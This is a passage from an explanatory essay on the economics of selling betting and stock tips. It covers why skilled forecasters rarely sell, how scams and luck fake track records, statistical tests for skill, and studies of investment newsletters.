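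*Labor market signals* (2026) reports a similar result for cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring these applicants more interviews. The letters also became less informative to recruiters.

Convincing text probably does more damage in tip selling than in freelance coding, because an employer soon finds out whether a website works, while a subscriber may follow bad picks for years. This is partly offset because a well-written match preview was never strong evidence of an edge. Language models probably have a larger effect on the number of sellers, since one person can now run a dozen services that each used to need a full-time writer.

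### Owners who give up little by selling

In *If an EA Is Truly Profitable, Why Sell It?*, a forum thread about automated trading programs, one user compares the question to asking "why restaurants sell food if they can eat it themselves". Another replies that eating a meal does not change the beef market, while selling a strategy to hundreds of traders may change the market it trades in. The reply is right about dilution, but some owners of signals, like restaurant owners, have a limited capacity to use what they sell.

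Lack of money is the simplest such limit. A bettor who stakes $100,000 a year with a 5% edge makes $5,000, so selling pays once q reaches 1.7%, and ten such sellers would stay in a market with 590 unskilled ones. But a skilled bettor's bankroll can grow quickly. Someone who wins 55% of bets at −110 and sizes them by the Kelly criterion doubles their money roughly every 500 bets. At 500 bets a year, $10,000 becomes about $320,000 in five years, if they withdraw nothing and can always get their bets accepted. A small bankroll is therefore a much better explanation for a newcomer selling tips than for a seller who advertises ten winning years.

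Fear of losses is another reason to sell. The bettor who stakes $1,600 on each of 500 bets makes $40,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about $34,000, and so loses money in roughly one year in eight. Subscription income is steadier. If the bettor would swap the gamble for a sure $25,000, the share of skilled sellers needed falls from 13.3% to 8.3%. Admati and Pfleiderer analysed this choice for share traders in *Selling and Trading on Information in Financial Markets* (1988). According to Cheynel and Levine's *Analysts' sale and distribution of non-fundamental information*, they found that a single informed trader who does not mind risk never sells the information to another trader, while a risk-averse one may. Selling spreads the risk across customers, each of whom bears only a little.

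In Kyle's setting, a seller with many customers who adds noise in the best way collects about 71% of what a lone insider would make. To sell, an owner would therefore have to be risk-averse enough to prefer a sure $7,100 to an uncertain profit that averages $10,000. Plenty of individuals would, but Cheynel and Levine doubt that the motive applies to analysts at large investment firms, which can spread the risk themselves. García and Sangiorgi (2011), in *Information Sales and Strategic Trading*, find that the best plan for a seller facing risk-averse customers is always either to sell very imprecise information to as many people as possible or to sell the most precise information to a few. The first plan is better when spreading risk matters more than competition among the customers, so even where a mass-market newsletter is a rational business, its content should be vague.

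Bookmakers give bettors a more specific reason to sell their picks. They commonly cut the maximum stake of customers who win, or who keep getting better odds than those on offer just before the match. If a bookmaker limits a skilled bettor to $50 a bet, 500 bets a year at a 5% edge bring in $1,250 instead of $40,000, and selling pays at almost any q. But the bookmaker can limit the subscribers too. If they follow winning picks for three months before losing access, each gains $75 instead of $300. The bookmaker can also subscribe and move the odds before most followers have placed their bets.

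Currency brokers that take the other side of their customers' trades face a similar temptation. In the same forum thread, a trader describes how a broker rerouted a winning account so that its orders went through at much worse prices. This is one person's story, but any firm that loses money when its customers win would prefer fewer winning customers.

Exchanges mostly remove this excuse. Kalshi, for example, collects its fees whoever wins, so it has little reason to turn winners away, although Betfair, a British betting exchange, has charged its most successful customers extra commission. Winners on an exchange are instead limited by the number of contracts on offer near the current price. That limit does not justify selling picks on heavily traded contracts or the shares of large companies. It is a better reason to sell picks on obscure contracts, but thin trading hurts a thousand subscribers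 more than it hurts one person trading on the picks alone.

An owner may also bet first and sell afterwards. The model assumes the owner must choose one or the other, which makes sense if followers' bets worsen the odds on the owner's later bets. If betting early keeps $30,000 of the $40,000, selling costs the owner only $10,000 and becomes worthwhile at a share of 3.3%. Subscribers get the pick after the owner's bet has moved the price, so this arrangement works best for the owner exactly when the tip has lost some of its value. The law treats betting before selling differently for shares and for bets.

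### Selling the use of a signal

Most people who can pick shares well but lack capital would do better to trade with other people's money than to sell tips. *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1990) compares a direct sale, where customers receive the signal, with an indirect sale, where they buy shares in a portfolio that the seller runs. A direct sale can let the seller charge customers the full value of the information, while a fund gives the seller more control over how they use it. The better method depends on how much of the information prices reveal.

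In the Kyle example, a hundred customers who each knew the share's value made $1,980 in total, and none of them would keep to a limit on their orders. A fund that places one order for all of them makes $10,000. A manager who takes 20% of the profit earns $2,000, slightly more than the customers could have paid for the tip, and the investors keep the other $8,000. If the owner of a good signal can raise money this way, their outside option is the manager's fee, not what their own savings would earn.

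But raising the money means convincing strangers, who find a fund manager as hard to judge as a tip seller. Allen's *Contracts to Sell Information* starts from the fact that anyone can claim to have superior information. He finds that informed people always do better to sell their information than only to trade on it, but cannot collect its full value because buyers doubt them. This seems to contradict the result that a lone insider never sells, probably because the two models make different assumptions about how a sale affects the price. In *The market for information and the origin of financial intermediation* (1990), Allen argues that the uncollected value leaves room for financial intermediaries, which exist because they can show more cheaply than an individual that the information is good. A skilled stock picker who sells a $40 newsletter has presumably failed to persuade any such firm,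 or prefers independence to money.

Firms that already trade may sell information for strategic reasons. Fishman and Hagerty (1995), in *The Incentive to Sell Financial Market Information*, argue that investment firms pay analysts and then sell their findings because selling commits a firm to trade aggressively, which leads rivals with the same information to trade less.

Kyle's formulas show how selling information can raise a firm's profit. If two firms know that the $100 share is really worth $103, each orders about 10,600 shares. Averaged over all possible news, each makes $4,714. Suppose one firm sells the information to two clients and charges them everything they gain from it. Four traders now compete, so the rival cuts its order to 7,500 shares and its average profit falls to $2,000. The selling firm and its clients together make an average of $6,000, all of which goes to the firm.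 If the firm had instead announced that it would triple its own order, the rival would not have believed it, because once the rival had cut back, the firm would have made more by ordering less than that.

The advantage disappears if the rival also sells. When both firms have two clients, each firm earns about $3,500, less than if neither had sold. The advantage also disappears when a firm sells to many clients, since a firm with a thousand clients and one rival would make about $630 in total. Fishman and Hagerty's argument can explain why a bank shares research with a handful of large clients, but it hardly explains a service with thousands of subscribers.

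### Information that survives sharing

Dilution is severe when everyone knows the same thing about what a share is worth. Information about other people's orders behaves differently. A broker may see that customers are about to sell heavily for reasons unrelated to the company, and anyone who knows this can buy from them at a low price and wait for it to recover. Cheynel and Levine put such an analyst into Kyle's model, alongside a trader who knows what the share is worth. The analyst sells the information to m customers, who trade against the uninformed orders. If the other trader knows the share's value exactly, their equations give the customers a total profit of

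½ × σv × σu × θ × m / ((m + 1) × √(1 + m(m + 2)(1 − θ)))

where θ is the share of the variation in uninformed orders that the analyst can predict. With perfect prediction (θ = 1) and the numbers used before, total profit grows as the information spreads:

| Traders with the information | Together earn if they know the share's value | Together earn if they know the uninformed orders |
|---|---|---|
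| 1 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $5,750 | $9,091 |
| 100 | $1,980 | $9,901 |

Customers still compete with one another, but their trades also offset much of the uninformed buying and selling. Market makers then have more reason to attribute any remaining imbalance to informed traders, so they move the price more for each share. Larger price moves make it more profitable to know which orders are uninformed, and this gain exceeds the loss from competition.

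The result depends on near-perfect knowledge. An analyst who can predict 99% of the variation does best with four customers, and one who can predict 99.9% does best with ten. A bank that sees its clients' orders could perhaps come close to that for some shares, but an app that uses message boards to estimate what the public is buying could not. This exception therefore does little to explain mass-market tips.

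Sellers can also limit dilution by offering something that few buyers know how to use. *Adventures on the Signal Market*, a 2019 blog post on why funds rarely buy signals, argues that the main obstacle is exclusivity. A signal costs nothing to copy and buyers cannot see who else has it, so they assume that everyone does and pay little. Vendors avoid this problem by selling raw data. Records of executives' private flights, for example, are worthless to a buyer without staff who can interpret them. This keeps the number of customers small without any promise from the seller, and each customer extracts a somewhat different signal. The post also mentions paying the seller a share of the profits, which some funds that collect strategies from outsiders have tried. It notes, however, that this encourages people to search past data until something appears to work.

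All of these are ways to sell to professionals. A consumer product has to be usable by anyone who buys it, so its seller cannot use complexity to limit the number of customers.

Forecasts bought for planning have no dilution problem to begin with. Bergemann and Ottaviani (2022), in *Information markets and nonmarkets*, define the value of information through the decision it improves:

value = (expected payoff when choosing after seeing the forecast) − (expected payoff when choosing without it)

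A caterer can hire a tent for $1,000 and loses $5,000 if it rains on an event without one. If the chance of rain is 30%, the caterer always hires the tent. With a perfect forecast, the caterer would hire it only when it rains, at an average cost of $300, so the forecast is worth $700 per event. It is still worth $700 to that caterer if a hundred others use it too.

Competition between customers can even favour wide sales. *Information Sale and Competition*, by Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi, shows that the seller's best offer depends on how customers compete. When a move by one customer makes the same move more attractive to the others, as when firms compete on price, the seller does best to offer its most accurate information to all of them. Traders are in the opposite position, because they push up the price for one another.

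Advisers can also sell honestly to people who want to hedge. An importer who would lose $1 million if a tariff passed might buy event contracts on the tariff to offset that loss, even at a small expected loss on the contracts. The importer needs an adviser to estimate how large the damage would be, which no market price shows.

In the selection model, a vendor of planning forecasts has a B of zero. Good vendors stay in the market as long as the fee covers the cost of making the forecast, however much bad vendors lower the fee, so an offer to sell isn't a warning sign in itself.

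### Tips that serve the seller's own position

Some traders share a tip because they profit when others act on it. Kovbasyuk and Pagano (2022), in *Advertising Arbitrage*, model a trader who has found a mispriced asset but cannot wait long for the price to correct. Advertising the information after taking a position brings in other buyers and speeds up the correction. The trader gains most when the mispricing is large and the information is precise and easy to explain. Because followers have limited attention, the trader usually does best by advertising only a few assets. Followers who act early enough can profit too, so a free and specific tip from someone who openly holds the asset may be sincere.

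Goldstein, Xiong and Yang (2023), in *Information Sharing in Financial Markets*, find that the less informed of two traders would voluntarily share information with the other. Suppose trader L has a rough idea of what a share is worth and trader H knows exactly. If L tells H the rough estimate, H can see where it is wrong and trades against the mistake. H's orders then offset part of L's effect on the price, so L can trade more at better prices. H has no similar reason to share, because L would use the information to compete. The traders in this model give information away instead of selling it, but the result is another reason to doubt free tips on social media, which may come from the people who know least even when nobody is trying to deceive.

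Other sellers intend to deceive. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) studies someone with real information who tells the truth often enough to be believed and sometimes lies to profit from the price movement. Because even honest forecasts are often wrong, the public can never be sure that a bad one was a lie, so they can do this repeatedly without being fully found out.

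Dishonest tips are hard to detect when even honest forecasters are often wrong. Suppose an honest forecaster is right 60% of the time, and a dishonest one with the same information reverses one forecast in ten, and so is right 58% of the time. If a subscriber initially thinks the two types are equally likely, one wrong tip lowers the probability that the seller is honest only from 50% to 48.8%. It would typically take about 3,600 tips from a dishonest seller for the odds of dishonesty to reach twenty to one. If honest forecasters were always right, one wrong tip would prove the seller dishonest. Benabou and Laroque conclude that the law may need to restrict trading by insiders where truthfulness is hard to verify.

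A skilled seller who trades against subscribers can do more harm than an unskilled one, because a good record leads subscribers to stake more. In the selection model, only unskilled sellers are a danger to buyers. A skilled seller who means to deceive also loses less by selling predictions than an honest one would, since the followers' money becomes part of the profit. Unskilled sellers can try something similar by buying a thinly traded share before recommending it, hoping subscribers will push the price up.

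*Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models analysts who care about their reputation and choose when to predict a future event. In the model, earlier predictions are more credible, later ones do more harm to the analyst's reputation, and an analyst who stays silent slowly gains respect. A subscription service that promises a pick every day can't stay silent. Even a skilled seller must send picks on days when they have no edge, which makes the average pick worse.

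### Buyers who pay for entertainment

In the selection model, the market collapses when too many unskilled sellers enter, yet people have paid for bad picks for generations. One explanation is that some subscribers pay for entertainment. They like having a chat group to follow or a reason to watch a match, and they know they will probably lose a little money, as most bettors do.

If subscribers get e dollars' worth of enjoyment whether or not the picks are any good, the fee becomes 300q + e. At $20 of enjoyment, the skilled bettor with the $40,000 outside option sells once q reaches 6.7%, and ten such bettors can share the market with 140 unskilled sellers. At $40, the bettor sells at any q. Buyers who overestimate q also raise the fee, which can draw in skilled bettors in much the same way. If buyers believe 20% of sellers are skilled when 2% are, they pay $60 for picks worth $6 on average,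 and every seller makes $60,000.

If buyers pay for entertainment, a skilled bettor can have a reason to sell picks, but a buyer who wants to make money has no more reason for confidence. A large, long-lived market can exist even if its sellers have no edge. Sellers also compete on how enjoyable they are, so the skilled ones don't necessarily become the most popular. A skilled bettor who sells mainly to entertain has no reason to include the best picks and profits more by keeping them for private use. A buyer may therefore pay a skilled person and still receive picks without an edge.

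Picks sold as entertainment can still harm subscribers by leading them to bet more. Someone who would have staked $1,000 a year for fun, but stakes $6,000 because they trust an app's picks, loses about $227 more on average at −110 if the picks are no better than coin flips, plus the fee. This extra loss depends on subscribers believing in the picks, which is hard to reconcile with their wanting only fun. If most subscribers wanted only fun, sellers would gain little by advertising their win rates.

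## Why track records and refund offers do not prove skill

A seller who could prove their skill would avoid the selection problem, since buyers would pay full value for that seller's picks and nothing for imitators' picks. Most sellers offer a winning record, a refund or a fee that depends on results. None of these keeps imitators out, because luck produces good records more often than people expect and sellers choose which records to show.

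### How long a record has to be

At odds of −110, the number of bets it takes to tell a 55% bettor from one who only breaks even is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the break-even rate and p₁ is the bettor's true rate. The 1.645 limits the chance that a bettor who only breaks even will pass the test to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a true 55% bettor an 80% chance of passing. With p₀ = 0.5238 and p₁ = 0.55, n is about 2,240, and the bettor passes by winning at least 54.1% of them. Someone who makes 500 bets a year needs four and a half years. Someone who picks five American football games a week over an 18-week season needs 25.

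Halving the gap between a bettor's win rate and the break-even rate roughly quadruples the number of bets needed to show skill. A bettor who wins 60% of the time could show it after about 260 bets, while one who wins 53.5% needs about 12,300. *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) reports that betting on home underdogs won 53.5% of the time from 2002 to 2011, above break-even. But those ten seasons had only about 2,700 games, and the home team was the underdog in a minority of them, so the record is far too short to show that the strategy makes money.

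Over 100 bets at −110, a coin-flipper has an 18% chance of winning at least 55, and a bettor whose true win rate is 55% has a 31% chance of losing money. Even after 500 bets, about 15% of coin-flippers are in profit. Showing skill at long odds takes more bets. A trader who buys contracts at 10 cents when the true chance is 10.5% has a 5% edge before fees, but would need to buy them on about 22,600 separate events to show it.

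For stock pickers, the usual test is the t-statistic, the average return divided by its standard error. A value of 2 is the conventional mark of a result that is unlikely to be luck. It follows from the definition of the Sharpe ratio that

t = Sharpe ratio × √(years of data)

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years of returns to have an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2, because its measured Sharpe ratio will fall below the true one about half the time. An 80% chance takes about 32 years. *What survives honest evaluation* (Gencay, 2026) tested a well-known strategy of holding assets whose prices have been rising. The strategy gained 55% over nine years with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49, which gives a t-statistic of only about 1.5. A portfolio with random weights gained 23% over the same period.

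Sellers who trade very often can prove their skill much faster. Gencay notes that a firm making thousands of trades a day gathers enough evidence within months, which a service that sends out a few share tips a week cannot do.

### Opposite picks

Even a perfect record doesn't prove skill, because a seller who is only guessing can arrange for someone to see one. *Predictions about the prediction scam* (Pun, Parsons and colleagues, 2008) describes the classic method. The seller writes to, say, 1,024 people, telling half of them that the home team will win and the other half that it will lose. After the match, the seller drops the 512 who got the wrong pick and splits the rest in the same way for the next match. After ten rounds, one person has seen ten correct picks in a row. Someone flipping a coin would manage that only once in 1,024 attempts on average, so this person seems to have excellent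 evidence of skill and may pay for the eleventh pick, which is no more reliable than a coin flip. A seller who starts with a million addresses ends up with nearly a thousand such people.

Pun and colleagues point out that email makes the scheme faster, because the sender can put all ten predictions in one message. Each of the 1,024 recipients gets a different combination, so one receives ten correct picks, ten receive nine and 45 receive eight. Spam filters also have only one chance to catch the sender.

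Ten correct picks in a row are weak evidence of skill, even from an honest seller. A bettor who wins 55% of the time is only 2.6 times as likely as a coin-flipper to get ten right in a row. If a buyer thinks 2% of sellers are that skilled, the streak should raise the buyer's estimate of the chance that this seller is one of them to about 5%.

A firm can advertise a genuine track record that doesn't prove skill by launching many AI pickers, waiting a year, closing the losers and promoting the best survivor. The pickers don't need to use different strategies. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports that two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the model's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

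The best of N unskilled records can be expected to exceed the true average by

(standard error of one record) × [0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))]

where z(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. The standard error of a win rate is 0.5/√(number of bets), and that of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 1/√(years). For coin-flippers, and for stock pickers who on average earn no more than cash, the best record would look like this:

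| Pickers launched | Best win rate after 500 bets | Best win rate after 2,240 bets | Best Sharpe ratio after one year | Best Sharpe ratio after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 53.5% | 51.7% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 55.7% | 52.7% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 57.3% | 53.4% | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The best record among a hundred coin-flippers looks better than an excellent bettor's after 500 bets, but is barely above break-even after 2,240. A firm selling random picks therefore does best to advertise its top record early and replace it with one from a new batch before it falls toward break-even.

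The table assumes that the pickers choose independently. Pickers built on the same model often choose the same shares, so a hundred of them may amount to only ten or twenty separate attempts. But a firm that wants one picker to end up with a spectacular record can instruct its pickers to choose different shares.

### Correcting for the records that nobody sees

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this arithmetic into a test. It compares a strategy's Sharpe ratio with the best that luck would produce in the same number of attempts, instead of with zero:

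deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period (such as a day), SR₀ is the highest Sharpe ratio expected from N unskilled attempts, given by the formula above, and T is the number of periods. Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are and kurtosis measures how often extreme returns occur, so a strategy with steady small gains and rare large losses gets a lower score. Φ converts the result to a probability, and the usual threshold for passing is 0.95.

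A picker with a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over four years scores 0.999 when judged alone, but only about 0.68, which fails, if it is the best of a hundred. To pass, the best of a hundred would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.1, compared with 0.8 for a single picker. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues give a related rule that researchers with five years of daily data should try no more than 45 variations of a strategy. The reason is that, under the formula for the best of N records, the best of 45 worthless variations over five years would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.

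*Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2013) gives a simpler correction for independent attempts. If a worthless strategy has a probability p of looking as good as the one on offer, the chance that at least one of N worthless strategies does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 5% and ten attempts, the chance is 40%. In another example, a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years shrinks to 0.32 if it was the best of 200 strategies tried. Harvey and Liu warn against halving every reported Sharpe ratio, since the correction should be severe for middling records and mild for outstanding ones.

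AI greatly increases the number of attempts. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had logged 545 trials before evaluating its main strategies over 139 days. With that many trials, luck alone would be expected to produce a best Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year, so a strategy would have had to beat that to show skill. Gencay had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 propose 100 strategies and chose the best on data from 2017 to 2021. It had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, against 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts, but it failed a test that corrected for 102 recorded trials, with a score of 0.86. From 2022 to 2025 it gained 4.7%, while holding all the shares gained 40.8%.

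The test depends on an honest count of trials, and a seller can easily leave out failed attempts. Gencay's system avoids this by running every strategy through a single evaluation program that logs it. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) distinguishes two measures of how long a record must be, only one of which accounts for the number of trials. A seller who quotes the other, the "minimum track record length", may sound rigorous while ignoring the main problem. The correction for the number of trials also doesn't catch look-ahead leakage. When Gencay deliberately gave one strategy the next day's returns, it passed with a perfect score.

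A skilled seller can also fail the test. In five smaller searches with the same model, Gencay found that every winning strategy went on to make money, though less than holding all the shares would have, and none passed. Although passing is good evidence of skill, sellers often fail only because their records are too short.

### Refund if wrong

Suppose a seller charges $100 for a pick and refunds the money if it loses. If the pick is a coin flip, the seller keeps the fee half the time and earns $50 on average. A seller who is right 55% of the time earns $55 on average, so skill adds only $5 per pick. A seller with no skill can also remove all risk by giving half of 100 customers one side of the bet and half the other, which guarantees $5,000.

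The refund does not cover the bet, though it makes the purchase feel safe. A buyer who bets $1,100 at −110 on the coin-flip pick makes $900 after the $100 fee if it wins and loses $1,100 if it doesn't. The average loss is $100, of which $50 goes to the bookmaker and $50 to the seller. If the "refund" is a free second pick, the seller keeps the $100 fee every time.

A guarantee keeps out unskilled sellers only if they must pay more than the fee for each wrong pick. If the fee is $100 per pick and the seller pays $200 for each wrong one, a seller who flips coins earns nothing on average, while a seller who is right 55% of the time earns an average of $10 per pick. If the payment is above about $222, the 55% seller loses money too. Within this narrow range, the sale is roughly an even-money bet with the customer. A skilled bettor might like those terms, but would have to find customers willing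 to accept them.

Refund guarantees that cover a whole season are better evidence of skill. If the seller refunds the fee unless 500 picks at −110 make a profit, a seller who picks at random keeps the fee about 15% of the time, and one whose picks win 55% of the time keeps it about 89% of the time. The random picker still earns an average of $15 for every $100 charged, which is profitable if writing the picks costs almost nothing.

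### Imitating skill under a performance fee

*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, shows that no fee that depends on the customer's profit can separate skilled from unskilled managers from their returns alone. Such a fee seems fairer because the seller earns only if the customer does.

An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), explains the trick with an invented manager called Oz, who has no skill and runs a $100 million fund. He sells options that each pay $1 million if some event with a 10% chance happens during the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. He sells 111 of them at their fair price of $100,000 each and puts all the fund's money, including the proceeds, into government bills that pay 4%. In nine years out of ten, the event does not happen and the fund gains 15.5%. If it does happen, the option holders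 take $111 million and the investors are left with about $4.5 million. Oz charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any gain above the 4% benchmark. Over five years he expects to collect more than $19 million in fees, and he has a 59% chance of avoiding a crash.

An unskilled manager can use this method to aim for any multiple x of the benchmark, by selling options that will pay their buyers with probability 1 − 1/x. The fund then ends the year at x times the benchmark with probability 1/x and at zero otherwise, so its average return equals the benchmark's. A manager who tries to fake an extra 3% a year for ten years succeeds with probability 1/1.03¹⁰, or 74%. An unskilled manager therefore expects at least 74% of the fees of someone who can deliver that extra 3% through skill.

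Penalties do not solve the problem. Suppose the manager puts up a deposit D and loses it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who beats the benchmark by a total factor of X could instead invest D themselves and gain D × (X − 1), so they will accept a fee F only if it is greater than that. An imitator gets F with probability 1/X and loses D otherwise, so they will accept if F/X is greater than D × (1 − 1/X). Multiplying both sides by X gives F > D × (X − 1), which is the skilled manager's condition. Any deposit that keeps out imitators therefore also keeps out skilled managers.

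The argument assumes that investors see only returns, that the imitator can sell options at a fair price, and, for the result on penalties, that managers care only about their average profit. The last assumption is doubtful. A 26% chance of losing the deposit may deter an imitator, while a skilled manager who never loses faces no such risk, so a large deposit probably keeps out some imitators in practice. The first assumption matters most, because investors who could see the options would understand where the returns came from. Foster and Young conclude that delayed bonuses and repayment clauses will not work unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies.

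Restrictions on trading also help, and *Portfolio Performance and Agency* finds them essential because a manager can otherwise undo the fee's incentives by trading. But a ban on options would still leave some room for manipulation, since frequent trading can also produce positive alpha without any ability to predict returns, according to Guasoni, Huberman and Wang.

A tip seller can do something similar with event contracts, without running a fund. If contracts priced at 95 cents win 95% of the time, a seller who recommends one after another has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. A follower who reinvests everything would then turn $100 into $279 before fees. The other 64% of the time, the follower loses all of it. Followers can't judge skill from a high win rate unless the seller also gives the prices.

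### Better evidence, and how to fake it

If an independent site time-stamps a forecast before the event, the seller cannot have written it afterwards. This also rules out leakage, which makes time-stamps particularly useful for AI pickers. But a time-stamp does not show what else the seller posted, so someone with 1,024 accounts can still carry out the opposite-picks scheme with every pick time-stamped. Some sellers keep picks private by first publishing a digital fingerprint of the text, which anyone can check against the pick once the seller reveals it. But a seller can publish fingerprints for both sides and reveal only the winner. The time-stamp should therefore cover a numbered series of picks, with the price available to a customer at that moment.

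A complete record that includes closed products gives the buyer the number of trials (N) needed to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio. Sellers can get around this by closing a failed service and starting again under another name, as Foster and Young expect Oz to do. Even if every seller is honest, customers will mostly hear about the lucky ones. If 10,000 sellers each pick 500 bets by flipping a coin, about 140 of them will win at least 55% of their bets. To account for this, buyers would need to know how many sellers started out, and nobody keeps that count.

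The quickest way to test a betting tipster is to compare the odds on their picks with the closing price, the last odds before the match begins. Odds become more informative as the match approaches. Miller and Rapach (2013) found this over the betting week in *An intra-week efficiency analysis of bookie-quoted NFL betting lines in NYC*, and *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) found that the average closing odds across bookmakers closely match the true chances. Whelan explains in *The Truth about Closing Line Value* that if the odds on a pick shorten after the bet, the bettor probably knew something the market had not yet taken into account.

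Comparing picks with the closing price takes far fewer bets than counting wins and losses, because the closing price replaces a noisy result with an estimate of the chance of winning. Suppose a seller's picks gain an average of one percentage point in implied probability by the close, with a standard deviation of three points. A buyer could detect that gain in about 56 picks, compared with about 15,500 using only wins and losses. *A view from the Pinnacle* supports using a sharp bookmaker's price as a yardstick, though it uses odds from before the close. Over 14 seasons of European football, there were 31,247 bets on which another bookmaker offered better odds than the true odds implied by Pinnacle's prices. Those bets had an expected return of 3.8% based on Pinnacle's odds, and they returned 3.6%.

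A bettor who beats the close may still not make a profit, because the bet also has to overcome the bookmaker's margin. Someone who bets at −110 and sees the odds close at −115, with the other side at −105, has beaten the close. But with the margin removed, those closing odds imply a 51.1% chance of winning, below the 52.38% needed to break even at −110. To reach that, the odds would have to close at about −122.

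A seller with many followers can pass the test without any information, because the followers' bets move the odds after the pick goes out. Odds are easiest to move in obscure matches, so the test works best on heavily traded matches and when it uses the average odds of several bookmakers. It works badly for event contracts that trade until the result is known, because the last price then almost matches the result. Shares have no equivalent of closing odds.

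Sellers' bets on their own picks can be strong evidence that they believe in them if the stakes are large compared with the fees. An unskilled seller who stakes $100 on each of 500 coin flips a year at −110 loses about $2,270 on average, a small expense against $40,000 in subscriptions. The seller would have to stake $1,760 a bet to wipe out that income. The seller can also bet the other way through a second account. Foster and Young make the same point about fund managers, who can offset their stake in the fund with private trades.

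Live contests prevent sellers from choosing their test period after the fact, and random players show how well luck alone could do. The random players should choose from the same list as the contestants, because the list itself can beat the market. Wang used 56 stocks of companies that are large today, and an equal investment in each would have returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. To measure stock selection alone, Wang replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. These tests used past market data, but the same scoring would work in a live contest.

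A contest of a few months mostly measures luck. Over four months, a player with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which is very good, would beat 95% of random players only about one time in seven. If 1,000 people with no skill enter, about 50 will beat 95% of random players, so the winner should be compared with the best of 1,000 random players. Seven of Wang's 91 runs ranked above 95% of their random versions, and a firm could have advertised any of them. Six others ranked below 95%, and both counts are higher than chance would produce.

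Each entry in Wang's benchmark includes all of the model's replies, so anyone can replay the trades and confirm the reported return. That stops contestants from inventing results, but they can still run a model with twenty seeds and submit the best run. In a live contest, they can enter twenty times under different names. When the prize goes to the highest return, a player who puts everything into one volatile share is also more likely to win than a skilled one who spreads the risk.

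## How well human tip sellers have done

The selection argument implies that most tips on sale have no edge, but not that they do worse than random picks. A seller with no information can't find the losing side any more easily than the winning one. Picks against the point spread that won only 40% of the time would be as useful as picks that won 60%, because a customer could bet the opposite way. The records of human sellers mostly fit the argument, but some studies of social media report advice that did worse than chance.

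### Investment newsletters

Investment newsletters are a good test of human tip sellers because an outsider tracked their performance. Mark Hulbert launched the *Hulbert Financial Digest* in 1980 to check what newsletters' advice was worth, and published it for 36 years, according to Kiplinger's *Investment Newsletters Lose Their Referee*. NBER's *Performance Evaluation in Financial Economics* puts the market at more than 500 newsletters with about 2 million subscribers.

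In *Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data* (1999), Metrick analysed every share recommendation that 153 newsletters made over 17 years. His data included letters that later closed, and left out records from before a letter entered the database, which tend to be flattering. He found no significant evidence of stock-picking ability. Some letters had excellent records, but no more of them than luck would produce, and good recent results did not predict good future ones.

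A few skilled letters could still have escaped notice, because the usual test detects a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 only about half the time, even with 17 years of returns. If eight of the 153 letters had been that good for all 17 years, about four would have passed the test, along with three or four lucky ones. Luck alone would occasionally produce seven or eight passes, and skilled letters with shorter records would have been even harder to detect.

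Jaffe and Mahoney (1999), in *The Performance of Investment Newsletters*, used Hulbert's archive for 1980 to 1996 and found that the recommended shares did not beat suitable benchmarks. A typical letter recommended 10 to 16 shares (CXO Advisory, *Classic Paper*). Letters with high returns were modestly more likely to keep earning high returns, but this persistence vanished in abnormal returns, which exclude returns from risk exposure. Letters with poor records were more likely to close. That looks like the opposite of adverse selection, since the best cars leave first in Akerlof's market, but the surviving letters were no better than the closed ones if the records mostly reflected luck.

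Other newsletters advise on how much to hold in shares and how much in cash. *Market timing ability and volatility implied in investment newsletters' asset allocation recommendations* (Graham and Harvey, 1996) covers 237 such strategies from 1980 to 1992. The letters did not recommend more shares before the market rose or fewer before it fell, and only a small number earned more on average than a steady portfolio with the same variance. Graham and Harvey (1997) extended the test to 326 strategies from 1983 to 1995 in *Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters*. They again found no skill in the group, though they thought letters on a hot streak might be worth following. Harvey said in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsletter Writers--What Do They Know?* that by one measure only 16.5% of letters gave valuable advice, and that most did worse than a constant mix of 70% shares and 30% Treasury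 bills.

That result is not necessarily worse than chance, because random market timing usually loses to a steady mix of shares and cash. Suppose a coin flip decides each month whether a letter holds only shares or only cash, and shares earn 6% a year more than cash. On average, the letter earns half of that premium, or 3%. A steady portfolio with 71% in shares has about the same volatility but earns 4.2% more than cash. The letter therefore trails by about 1.2 points a year through random timing alone, before its readers pay for the subscription and the extra trades.

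Newsletters' records support the prediction that most tips have no edge, but they provide little evidence about whether skilled forecasters chose not to sell tips because they had better options. The records would have looked much the same if hardly anyone, tip seller or not, could beat the market.

### Analysts and copy trading

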